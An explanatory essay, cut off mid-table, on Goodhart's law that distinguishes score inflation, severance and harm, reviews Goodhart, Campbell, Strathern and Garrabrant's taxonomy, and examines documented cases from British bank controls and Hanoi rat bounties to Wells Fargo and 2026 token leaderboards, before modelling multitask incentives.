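# How a measure loses its meaning when the people it scores optimise it

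## What does it mean for a measure to be severed from its target?

People in many fields have separately observed that a number that tracks something important tends to track it less well once people have a reason to raise the number. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. School test results are the standard example, and others include hospital waiting times, crime statistics, citation counts and credit scores. The term has since spread to education, public administration, management and, more recently, machine learning, where an algorithm rather than a person often raises the number.

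Writers may use "severed from its target" to mean any of several different events. A single hypothetical school system is enough to show how they differ.

### A school judged by its test results

Suppose an education authority wants to know how much the pupils in each of its schools learn. Learning is the *target*, which the authority cares about but cannot observe directly. So it sets a yearly test and looks at each school's average mark. The average mark is the *measure*, which many writers call a proxy, and each school's average is its *score*. The authority is the *scorer*, since it sets the test and acts on the results. The schools are *the scored*, and their budgets depend on the results. The *stakes* are how much a school gains from a higher score.

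Even an honest test measures its target imperfectly. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the practical reasons: a test can include only so many items, and a scorer who must decide this year cannot use information that arrives years later. Because of this gap between the test and its target, a school can raise its score in two ways.

*Improvement* raises the score by raising the target, while *gaming* raises the score but leaves the target unchanged. If a teacher finds a better way to explain fractions, marks go up because the pupils understand fractions better. A teacher who corrects answer sheets after the test is gaming the score, as is a head who suggests that the weakest pupils stay at home on test day.

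*Cosmetic conformity* is gaming that spends real resources on looking the way a standard requires, without falsifying anything. Suppose markers give credit for essays with five paragraphs and a quotation in each. A school can spend a whole term teaching pupils to write such essays, and they will do so, but without arguing or reasoning any better than before.

Computer scientists who study automated decisions make the same distinction. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes gaming as a change in a person's features that doesn't change the true label (qualified or not qualified). *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) draws the situation as a graph, with people on one side and the scorer's criteria on the other. A blue line joins a person to a criterion they can meet by improving, and a red line joins them to one they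 can meet by gaming. The graph leaves out any action that is not worth taking to get the favourable decision. The scorer sees the reported features but not the colour of the line. The education authority is in the same position, since a mark of 70 looks the same however the school got it.

Whether a change in behaviour counts as gaming or improvement depends on the target. When students practise pacing themselves for a timed maths exam, they are gaming it if the authority cares about mathematics, but arguably improving if it cares about performance under pressure. Some disputes over "teaching to the test" are about what the test was meant to measure.

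### Inflation, severance and harm

Three things can go wrong once schools' budgets depend on marks. Scores may rise generally without a matching rise in learning, which is *inflation*. The schools' response may make the measure a worse predictor of learning than it was, which is *severance*. Or the pupils may end up learning less. People tend to confuse these because they often occur together, but each can happen alone. In the invented figures below, each school's score starts out equal to its pupils' learning, on a scale of 0 to 100.

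| | School A | School B | School C | School D | School E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: learning and score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Inflation only: new score | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Severance only: new score | 60 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Harm only: new learning | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

In a case of inflation alone, every school drills its pupils on past papers and gains 10 marks. Nobody has learned more, but the schools keep the same order and the same gaps between their scores. An authority that knows about the drilling can subtract 10 marks to recover the original scores. If it does not know, three schools will reach a fixed pass mark of 65 instead of two.

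Scores can be severed from learning without inflating only if schools differ in *gaming ability*, meaning how easily each can raise its score without improving. Suppose A gains 30 marks by gaming and B gains 20, while C, D and E gain none, and the exam board rescales the results, as some boards do, to keep the overall average at 60. No pupil has learned any less, but the correlation between score and learning falls from 1 to about 0.45. If the authority closes the lowest-scoring school, it will close C, whose pupils learn more than those at A or B.

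Optimising a measure can harm the target even when the measure still ranks schools correctly. Suppose the target includes science and music, which the test leaves out, and every school replaces those lessons with practice papers that turn out not to raise marks. Learning drops by 10 points at every school, but the scores don't change and the ranking is still perfect. The authority could not tell from the marks that learning had dropped.

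Whether heavy pressure on a measure harms the target can depend on where the people being scored started. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth gives an example with two valuable features, *x* and *y*, whose sum is the true value. Limited resources impose the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Suppose *x* is a school's performance in tested subjects and *y* its performance in untested ones. The best a school can do is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. If the scorer rewards only *x* and the school maximises it, *x* ends at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for a school that started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for a school that started with 2 of each, because that school had been leaving resources unused.

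The technical literature separates the outcomes too, but its terms are inconsistent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when further pursuit of the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades to nothing among the top scorers while the goal itself keeps rising. Both papers model increasingly strict selection, with nobody gaming the measure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) coined "proxy failure" for a divergence, often partial, between measure and goal. Neth borrows the term but applies it to cases where the true value goes down. The severance row of the table is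 therefore a proxy failure only in the first sense.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern each claimed

The three sentences that people quote most often on this subject make different claims.

Goodhart's law came out of Britain's experience with a new system of monetary management after 1971, the subject of his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984). He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In the school system, the regularity is the relationship between marks and learning, and the pressure is the authority's decision to manage schools by their marks. His claim can hold even if nobody cheats, and whether or not pupils end up learning less.

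The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to distort the processes it is supposed to track. Unlike Goodhart, he predicted harm to those processes as well as to the indicator. He used schools as an example. Achievement tests may well be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but when the scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and also distort the education.

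The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, a comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing Keith Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. "Target" here means an official aim. That is close to the opposite of the sense defined above, the thing that a measure stands in for, which is the only sense used from here on.

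Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more it becomes an expectation, the less well it distinguishes between students. This is a claim about lost information, close to Goodhart's. But the slogan omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", and its word "good" could refer to any row of the table.

David Manheim (2023) writes in *Building less-flawed metrics* that Campbell, the social scientist, saw participants exploiting metrics, while Goodhart, the economist, saw an inference about a system break down when the system's rules changed. Both descriptions can fit one event. In the school system, for example, the authority can no longer reliably infer learning from marks because some schools exploit them.

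### Four ways for the link to break

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematical foundations of AI, proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. David Manheim and Garrabrant refined the list in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They define a Goodhart effect as what happens when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses because of optimisation. Garrabrant's running example is height as a proxy for basketball skill.

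- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the largest lucky errors. A random seven-foot person will probably play worse than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example is only 6′3″. Garrabrant calls this variant the most benign and the hardest to avoid.
- **Extremal.** The relationship held over the ordinary range and fails at the far end. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Either the scorer fitted too simple a curve to ordinary cases, or different causes take over at the extreme.
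- **Causal.** The measure and the goal go together, but acting on the one does not move the other. Someone who wants to be taller will not get there by practising basketball.
- **Adversarial.** Another party, with goals of its own, breaks the link. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Garrabrant regards the adversarial variant, the variant that concerns people who respond to being scored, as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. In his 2017 account, a scorer selects whatever has a high value on the measure, while another party has a different goal that competes with the scorer's for the same resources. If that party knows the measure, it gains by making high values occur where its own goal is served. High values then no longer show where the scorer's goal is served.

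The 2018 paper splits this in two, according to whether the scorer has changed what the other party wants.

In the branch that Manheim and Garrabrant call *adversarial misalignment*, the scorer has offered the other party nothing. The scorer's measure is *M* = *G* + *X*, where *G* is the scorer's goal and *X* is everything else that moves the measure. In the school system, *G* is learning, and part of *X* is exam technique. Suppose a textbook publisher wanted sales before the test existed. He learns what the test rewards and writes a book that teaches technique, so sales and *X* rise together. When the authority picks high-scoring schools for extra money, it partly selects for high *X*, and so for schools that bought the book. In the paper's model, the other party selects on the product of its own goal and *X*. The scorer's selection can create a positive correlation between that product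 and the other party's goal among the selected cases, even if the two are uncorrelated across all cases.

In the branch called *cobra effects*, after a story about a bounty on dead snakes, the scorer creates the motive. A reward adds the scorer's measure, *M*, to whatever the other party already wanted, so new goal = old goal + *M*. Once she is offered a bonus for a high average mark, a teacher who cared about her pupils and her free evenings also cares about the mark. She then looks for a cause of the mark that did not vary, or that nobody recorded, when the authority first checked marks against learning, such as attendance on the day of the test. Before the bonus, every pupil sat the test, so attendance could not explain differences in marks and the authority had no reason to record it. After the bonus, the weakest pupils stay home on test day, which raises the average. In a non-causal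 version, the teacher tampers with nothing and only selects harder on the measure, for instance by steering pupils who already test well into her class.

A loan applicant belongs in the same branch as the publisher, since he wanted the money before the lender settled on a credit score. A teacher on a bonus belongs in the other branch. In practice, an authority can weaken the teacher's motive by cutting the bonus, while the publisher will go on wanting sales. The distinction is better than the paper's labels for it. The paper puts "Campbell's law" in the branch without incentives, but Campbell's own examples include teaching contractors whose pay depended on their pupils' test gains.

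### The trouble with "adversarial", and a working definition

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post written in reply to Garrabrant, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and is defined differently from the others. The regressional and extremal variants (and perhaps the causal one) have statistical definitions, while the adversarial one is defined by the presence of agents. This mixed vocabulary makes it very hard to show that the categories do not overlap, or that together they cover everything. The post also doubts that the regressional variant belongs on the list, since an imperfect measure that stays exactly as imperfect as before has not stopped being a good one. Its author has mostly come to accept the mixed vocabulary and grants that "adversarial" is a worthwhile category, but still wants it subdivided and largely stands by the objection to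 the regressional variant.

The categories do overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede in their paper when they write that other agents can produce Goodhart effects in any of the ways described earlier. Manheim goes further in his answer to the post. He says that he and Garrabrant had been clear that the adversarial case needed more work, and that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" identifies who broke the link between measure and target, while the other three labels describe how it broke. The case of the teacher who sends weak pupils home is then adversarial because of who broke the link and causal because of how it broke.

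A usable definition should therefore give both the statistical effect and its cause. From here on, severance means a fall in how well a measure predicts its target, caused by the responses of the people it scores. It can be partial, as in the table, where the highest score still belongs to the best school. It also does not require bad intentions. John and colleagues argue that proxy failure can occur without intention or awareness, and a teacher may sincerely believe that her drilling helps.

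The causal half of the definition excludes some cases that look like severing. If the authority looks only at its top tenth of schools, the correlation between marks and learning will usually be lower there than across all schools, even though no school has changed what it does. The link also weakens without any response from schools when the syllabus changes but the test doesn't. And if weak schools truly catch up, the marks bunch together and the correlation can drop even though nobody has gamed the test, so it helps to check also how far off a prediction of learning from a given mark would typically be.

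To detect any of this, the authority needs a *comparison measure*, a second, unrewarded measure of the same target, such as an unannounced test given to a sample of pupils. Inflation shows up as marks that rise on the rewarded test but stay flat on the comparison test. Severance shows up as a growing difference between how the two tests rank the schools. Harm shows up as falling marks on the comparison test, provided that it covers science and music.

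## Which well-known cases are documented?

Writers on Goodhart's law repeat the same few stories, but some are much better documented than others. A central bank's own accounts support one of the six below, while another has no known supporting document.

| Case | Target | Measure | What the scored did | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British banks, 1973–80 | Moderate growth of money and credit | Growth of interest-bearing deposits | Arranged loans that stayed off their balance sheets | Strong: the central bank's own figures |
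| Delhi cobras | Fewer cobras | Dead cobras handed in | Supposedly bred them | Anecdote |
| Hanoi rats, 1902 | Fewer rats, less plague | Tails handed in | Released tailless rats, bred and smuggled others | Good: colonial archives |
| Soviet nails | Useful nails | Weight of output | Supposedly made one giant nail | A cartoon, though similar conduct with other goods is documented |
| Wells Fargo, 2002–16 | Customers who want and use the bank's products | Accounts opened | Opened accounts without customers' consent | Strong: regulators' orders and the bank's admissions |
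| Meta and Amazon, 2026 | Productive use of AI | Tokens consumed | Reportedly ran needless tasks | Press reports, mostly from anonymous staff |

### British banks and the "corset"

In 1971 the Bank of England replaced its direct controls on bank lending with market instruments, mainly interest rates. In *Competition and credit control* (2015), Charles Goodhart calls this a decisive break and judges that over the next few years it did more for competition than for the control of credit.

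A central bank cannot set inflation directly, so it looks for some quantity of money whose growth has tracked national income. A central-banking blog has reposted a first-person account by Goodhart as *Goodhart's law* (2018), without giving its source. In it, he recalls that each country naturally picked the quantity with the most stable record. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities the central banks had picked. He calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation.

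Much of that breakdown can be explained without gaming. Goodhart lists the oil shock, the jump in inflation, a property boom and bust, and sharp swings in interest rates. Banks were also free to compete after 1971, and they bid hard for large "wholesale" deposits to fund the loans that customers wanted. *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, the Bank of England's 1982 review of its own controls, reports that bank lending to the private sector grew by 33% during 1973, and M3, a broad measure of money that includes those large deposits, by 28%.

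Some of the growth in M3 came from "round tripping". A large company would borrow on its overdraft and redeposit the money at a higher wholesale rate, which swelled M3 without financing anything. The company was profiting from the gap between the two interest rates and had no reason to care about M3, so it was not gaming the measure. Garrabrant's regressional variant probably contributed too, since a relationship chosen for its past stability usually owes some of that stability to luck that will not last.

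The gaming is easier to see in how banks responded to the "corset", the nickname for a scheme the Bank of England announced in December 1973. It applied to a bank's interest-bearing eligible liabilities, which were essentially its interest-bearing sterling deposits. If these grew faster than a set rate, the bank had to place an interest-free deposit with the Bank of England. The required deposit started at 5% of the excess and rose to 50% for the largest excesses. The Bank of England ran the scheme three times between 1973 and 1980.

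Suppose a company wanted to borrow £1 million. Ordinarily a bank would take the money from an investor, lend it to the company, and report higher total deposits. Under the corset, the company could instead write a bill promising to pay £1 million on a fixed date, which the bank guaranteed and the investor bought. The company still got its money, the investor still had a safe claim that he could sell, and the bank still carried the risk of the company defaulting. But the guarantee was only a contingent liability, so it appeared neither in the bank's controlled deposits nor in the money supply.

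The Bank called this "cosmetic" disintermediation, and it is close to pure cosmetic conformity, since it was legal, took some arranging and falsified nothing. The Bank's estimates of guaranteed bills held outside the banking system, known as the "bill leak", follow the scheme closely:

| Period of the corset | Near the start | At the end or peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 to February 1975 | £350 million | £500 million | £320 million (late 1976) |
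| November 1976 to August 1977 | £320 million | £430 million | £150 million (early 1978) |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | £710 million | nearly £2,700 million | under £500 million |

The use of bills rose and fell three times in step with the controls, which a general fashion for bills would not explain. The bill leak had grown by only about £150 million during the corset period that ended a few months before Goodhart made his remark in Sydney, and the British government did not publish formal monetary targets until 1976. The most striking evidence of banks dodging the controls therefore dates from after Goodhart stated his law, and cannot be what he was mainly describing.

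Banks had other ways round the corset. They could relabel money placed with the discount houses (specialist dealers in short-term debt) so that it counted as a deduction from their controlled deposits. They also seem to have built up deposits when they expected the corset to return, so that they would start from a higher base. Between July 1977 and June 1978, when the corset was not in force, the controlled deposits grew by 21% while sterling M3, the official target by then, grew by 14%. The authorities responded by backdating the base. After exchange controls ended in October 1979, business could also move offshore.

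Sterling M3 consequently understated credit while the corset was in force and overstated credit growth once it was abolished. In the first month after abolition, the bill leak fell by £1,000 million and sterling M3 rose by more than 5%. The Bank of England admits it had considerable difficulty telling returning business from new growth. Analysts could partly correct the distortion by estimating the bill leak from published figures, adding it back, and quoting an "adjusted" sterling M3. The Bank argued against bringing the bills under the controls, because the business might then have moved somewhere harder to measure.

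The Bank was reviewing its own scheme, so its account needs some caution, but the review is unflattering and the deposit and bill figures are specific. The effect on the economy is much less clear, because each time the government announced the corset alongside other measures, such as higher interest rates or spending cuts. The Bank concedes that nobody can know how the money supply would have grown without the corset.

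### Cobras in Delhi and rats in Hanoi

In the usual telling, a British governor of Delhi pays a bounty for dead cobras. Residents breed cobras to collect it, and the government cancels the scheme when it finds out. The breeders then release their worthless snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before.

In the cobra story, people in Delhi bred cobras on a large scale to collect a British bounty and then released them. The German economist Horst Siebert gave the story its name in his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), and citations usually go back no further, though the anecdote may well be older. The standard versions give no year, governor's name or sum, and cite no archival document. British authorities in India did pay rewards for venomous snakes in the nineteenth century, so a bounty and some cheating are plausible, but this doesn't show that the story is true. Until someone finds a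 record, the story can illustrate the mechanism but should not count as evidence for it.

The Hanoi case is much the same, but it is documented in French colonial records. The historian Michael Vann found it there and published it in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), and later as a graphic history with the illustrator Liz Clarke. The dead rats in the title of John and colleagues' paper refer to this case.

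Rats thrived in the sewers the French had built under the European quarter of Hanoi, and scientists had recently linked rats to plague. In April 1902 the administration began sending paid Vietnamese rat-catchers into the sewers. They killed roughly 8,000 rats in the first week or so and about 20,000 on the best day in June, but the rats showed no sign of running out. The administration then opened the hunt to the public and offered one cent for each tail. It asked for tails because it did not want to dispose of heaps of carcasses.

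That choice meant the measure did not reliably count even dead rats, the crudest version of the target. Officials began to notice live rats without tails. Catchers had apparently cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they could breed and supply more tails. Inspectors also found people raising rats on the outskirts of the city and others smuggling them in from the countryside. The administration dropped the bounty.

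Vann's account is the best evidence for any of the bounty stories, but the records come from colonial officials who had a failed policy to explain and a low opinion of the people they governed. We can't determine from these records what share of the tails came from farmed or released rats. It is also unclear whether the cheating caused the campaign to fail. The sewers were an ideal habitat, and the earlier hunt, which paid for whole rats, had not cleared them either, so Hanoi might have had nearly as many rats even if nobody had cheated on the tail bounty.

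### The Soviet nail factory

In a well-known story, a Soviet factory whose target for nails is set in tons makes a few enormous ones, or in some versions a single nail. Longer versions add an earlier target for the number of nails, which the factory meets by making thousands of useless pins.

The giant nail comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, the Soviet Union's official satirical magazine. It showed a single nail hanging the length of a workshop, with the month's plan fulfilled. The British economist Alec Nove, a specialist on Soviet planning, retold it as a joke in his books. Later writers often left out the magazine and described the factory as if it were real.

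Readers recognised the behaviour in the cartoon, and economists found many examples of it in other goods. Nove reported that factories made sheet steel and paper too thick and heavy because planners measured output in tons. Factories made window glass too heavy when their targets were in tons and too thin when they were in square metres. Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as they could because their output was measured by weight.

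In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the American economist Joseph Berliner examined how managers worked in more detail, drawing on interviews with Soviet émigrés and on the Soviet press. Managers' bonuses depended heavily on meeting the output plan. They understated what their plants could produce, hoarded materials, and shifted production to whatever counted most towards the plan, and some falsified their reports. They also avoided exceeding the target by too much, because planners tended to raise the next one to match.

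Making steel too heavy was gaming, but the steel was real and somebody used it, so it still served the target's purpose, though wastefully. Berliner's informants had left the Soviet Union and had their own views of it, but the Soviet press reported similar problems and had no obvious motive to invent them. The record lacks any estimate of how much output was distorted in this way.

### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

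Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted its customers to use many of its products. It tracked how many products each household held and gave branch staff demanding sales goals. Staff could earn bonuses and promotion for meeting the goals and risked losing their jobs for missing them.

According to a September 2016 consent order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, some Wells Fargo employees opened deposit accounts without customers' knowledge and moved money into them from the customers' existing accounts, so that the new accounts looked active. They also applied for credit cards in customers' names and invented email addresses to enrol people in online banking. The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 card applications that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees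 over such practices.

The penalties in 2016 totalled $185 million: $100 million to the Bureau, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles. In 2017 a wider review of 165 million accounts opened since 2009 raised the number of potentially unauthorised ones to about 3.5 million. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and admitted to conduct from 2002 to 2016.

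Those counts are estimates based on patterns of account activity, so they probably include some accounts that customers agreed to and then never used. The review could also miss accounts that customers accepted under pressure but did not need, because it covered only accounts opened without consent.

Most of what the regulators describe is falsification, which is gaming but not cosmetic conformity. Many of the relationships the bank counted did not exist. The extra accounts also had little to do with the bank's real aim, since by the Bureau's figures only about 85,000 of the 1.5 million deposit accounts incurred fees, for a total of around $2 million.

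### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

The newest case concerns tokens, the units of text (about four characters each) that AI models process and AI companies bill for. On 6 April 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Meta employees were competing for titles such as "Token Legend" on an internal leaderboard of token use. An employee had built it from company data and called it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250.

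Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, with the top user accounting for 281 billion. She also reports that some employees ran AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for hours to maximise their usage.

At Amazon, the pressure to use AI came partly from management. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported in May that the company had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Some employees told the paper that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary activity. Amazon had told staff that token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees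 did not believe it, and one said managers were looking at the data.

Some accounts of engineers inflating their AI use are second-hand, from people describing their colleagues. The clearest admission comes from a Microsoft engineer who worried about job security and told *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, about inflating their own numbers. The engineer asked an AI system questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features that nobody would build, and used an agent for jobs that were quicker by hand. At Salesforce, an engineer described colleagues who looked up one another's spending and then aimed slightly above the average.

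This is an unusually clear case of cosmetic conformity. The agents really run and the count is accurate, so nobody has falsified anything. A fake account at Wells Fargo cost the bank very little to create, but a wasted token costs as much as a useful one, and the employee who gains from the higher score doesn't pay for it.

It is unclear how much money the companies lost, because nobody has published the share of usage that was padding at either one. The available estimates cover useful work and padding together. Munis estimates that the top user's tokens cost more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. Gergely puts Meta's total for the month at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and suggests that discounts could reduce it to a little more than $100 million. At Munis's price, it would be about $300 million. Gergely thinks the spending was "in large part" senseless, but he had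 spoken to only a few engineers. Meta could presumably estimate the share that was padding, since Gergely's sources say that colleagues can view the prompts behind each run.

Meta's aim is also somewhat unclear. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. That would make heavy use a fair sign of good work, at least for that engineer. One long-serving Meta engineer told Gergely he suspected the real aim was to generate records of AI use to train Meta's next coding model. If so, the company wanted more usage, although throwaway tasks sound like poor training material.

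Claudeonomics went down two days after the report. The reason given in a notice was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked to by the company, so the closure does not show that Meta thought the tokens were wasted. Amazon, by contrast, retired KiroRank, another leaderboard built by employees, over concerns that it encouraged people to chase usage, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

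Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by mid-June. On 27 October, Amazon issued engineering guidelines telling engineers and managers that consuming more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. The company still expects AI to be at the centre of software engineering.

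### What cases like these can establish

A well-documented case can show that a mechanism occurs. People in Hanoi did cut tails off live rats, and British banks did replace deposits with guaranteed bills. When the behaviour also comes and goes with the reward, as the switch to bills did three times, the case gives good reason to think the reward caused it.

These cases can't show how often this happens, because writers pick them for having gone wrong. Shopify built a token leaderboard in 2025, before the others, and Gergely reports that it worked well. Shopify's head of engineering looked into what the heaviest users were doing, and the company later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. That account comes largely from the executive in charge, which is a reason for some caution here too. But leaderboards that cause no trouble rarely make the news, and nobody knows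 how many there are.

Even for a single case, there is usually no figure for how common gaming was. Wells Fargo is the exception, because its review covered all 165 million accounts and flagged about 2% of them. But that figure describes one bank, which became famous because the practice there was so bad, and it excludes accounts that customers agreed to but didn't need.

The net effect is even harder to determine, because it depends on what would have happened without the measure. Amazon's weekly target may have led some developers to learn a tool that now saves them time, while their colleagues had agents doing pointless work overnight. Amazon can't judge whether the target was worth setting from reports of the pointless work alone, even if they are accurate.

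## How can people raise a score without improving what it stands for?

Rat-catchers in Hanoi, branch staff at Wells Fargo and engineers at Meta raised their scores in very different ways. Most of what they did, like most of what people do in response to any score, falls into one of five types. The hypothetical school system has an example of each.

| Response | Example | Effect on the score | Effect on learning |
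|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the target | A teacher finds a better way to explain fractions | Rises | Rises |
| Shift effort to what the test covers | Arithmetic replaces some science lessons | Rises | More arithmetic, less science; the total can go either way |
| Conform cosmetically | Pupils practise five-paragraph essays with a quotation in each | Rises | None, apart from the teaching time it uses up |
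| Change who or what gets measured | The weakest pupils stay home on test day | Rises | None, or a day lost for the absent pupils |
| Falsify | A teacher corrects the answer sheets | Rises | None |

The damage to the measure differs from row to row. If arithmetic replaces science, the mark still measures arithmetic fairly, but the authority can no longer use it to judge how science is going. Essay practice changes what the mark itself means, because it weakens the link between writing a well-formed essay and being able to argue. If weak pupils stay home, every mark is still correct, but the average describes a different group of children. The mark from a corrected answer sheet doesn't describe any pupil's work.

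Shifting effort toward what a test measures is hard to classify as either improvement or gaming. Arithmetic is part of what students should learn, so a teacher who spends more time on it improves one part of their learning while weakening another.

In *Holding Accountability to Account*, Rothstein draws lessons for schools from performance incentives in other fields, and groups the problems similarly. His headings include goal distortion, "cream-skimming" (taking on the easy cases) and untrustworthy statistics. Another is the definition of subgroups, a less obvious way to change what gets measured. If the authority makes allowances for disadvantaged pupils, a school gains by classifying more of its pupils as disadvantaged.

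Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by moving real shipments from one year to another and paying for services before receiving them, at some cost to the firm. Salespeople at Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, earned commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced lawsuits alleging that its salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to sell them more, which would be falsification.

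All-or-nothing rewards give people an extra reason to game the measure, whatever it is. A manager who has already secured this year's bonus gains nothing from another sale in December and may gain a lot by delaying it until January. If the bonus grew steadily with earnings, he would have much less reason to care when the sale was made.

### Rewarding one task among several

In the standard economic model of incentives before 1991, a worker had a single task. The main drawback of paying by results was risk, since a cautious worker dislikes pay that depends partly on luck. Economists therefore found it puzzling that so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation based on a model in which the worker has several tasks. They introduced it with an American dispute over paying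 teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would give up on curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression to teach the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the burden on her depends on all her efforts together. Those efforts produce something the scorer values. They also produce measurements, which may contain errors and may miss some tasks entirely. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. She increases her effort on each task until the pay from a little more would only just make up for the added burden.

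Suppose the authority can measure basic skills perfectly and higher-order thinking not at all, and that teachers do some teaching of both for their own reasons. The best pay rate for basic skills is then

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more teaching of thinking. *C*₁₂ is how much harder extra work on basic skills makes it to teach thinking, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The fraction is the amount of thinking that each extra unit of basic skills displaces. If *B*₁ is 3, *B*₂ is 4 and each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking, the best rate is 3 − 2 = 1, a third of what basic skills are worth. If it displaces 0.8 of a unit, the formula gives −0.2, which means the authority would have to fine teachers for good results. Since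 any teacher could lower her pupils' marks without effort to avoid the fine, the best the authority can do is pay nothing for results, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly and those skills are valuable.

Under the same formula, if teaching basic skills makes thinking easier to teach, *C*₁₂ is negative and the best reward rate is higher than *B*₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom take the argument furthest with the example of a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. They assume that the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured care, and that an hour spent on one thing tires the builder exactly as much as an hour spent on another. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, and so will do some without any incentive. Under these assumptions, any bonus for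 speed, however small, draws all of the builder's effort away from care, and the best contract is a flat fee. The assumptions are extreme, and a small bonus would presumably draw less effort away from care if the builder took some pride in his work.

Some patterns in real contracts fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. They argue that a franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, while a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might raise sales at the expense of that value. The people who buy a franchise probably also differ from those who take a salaried job, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Paying by results can work well when a job is narrow and easy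 to check. Gibbons cites a study by the economist Edward Lazear of a company that installs car windshields, where output rose after a switch from salaries to piece rates, partly because piece rates attracted more productive workers.

### Teaching and drill

A small version of the model shows how much harm a distorted measure can do. A teacher chooses an amount of teaching, *a*, and an amount of drill, *b*. The effort costs her (*a*² + *b*²)/2. Learning, the target, is *G* = 2*a*, so drill adds nothing to it. The test score is *M* = *a* + 2*b*, so a unit of drill raises the score twice as much as a unit of teaching. The authority pays her *s* for each point of *M*.

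She gains *s* from each unit of teaching and 2*s* from each unit of drill. With this cost function, she chooses *a* = *s* units of teaching and *b* = 2*s* units of drill. The score is then *s* + 4*s* = 5*s*, and four fifths of it comes from drill.

Pay only transfers money from the authority to the teacher, so the surplus they share is the value of the learning minus the cost of her effort.

| Pay rate *s* | Teaching | Drill | Score | Learning | Cost of effort | Surplus |
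|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
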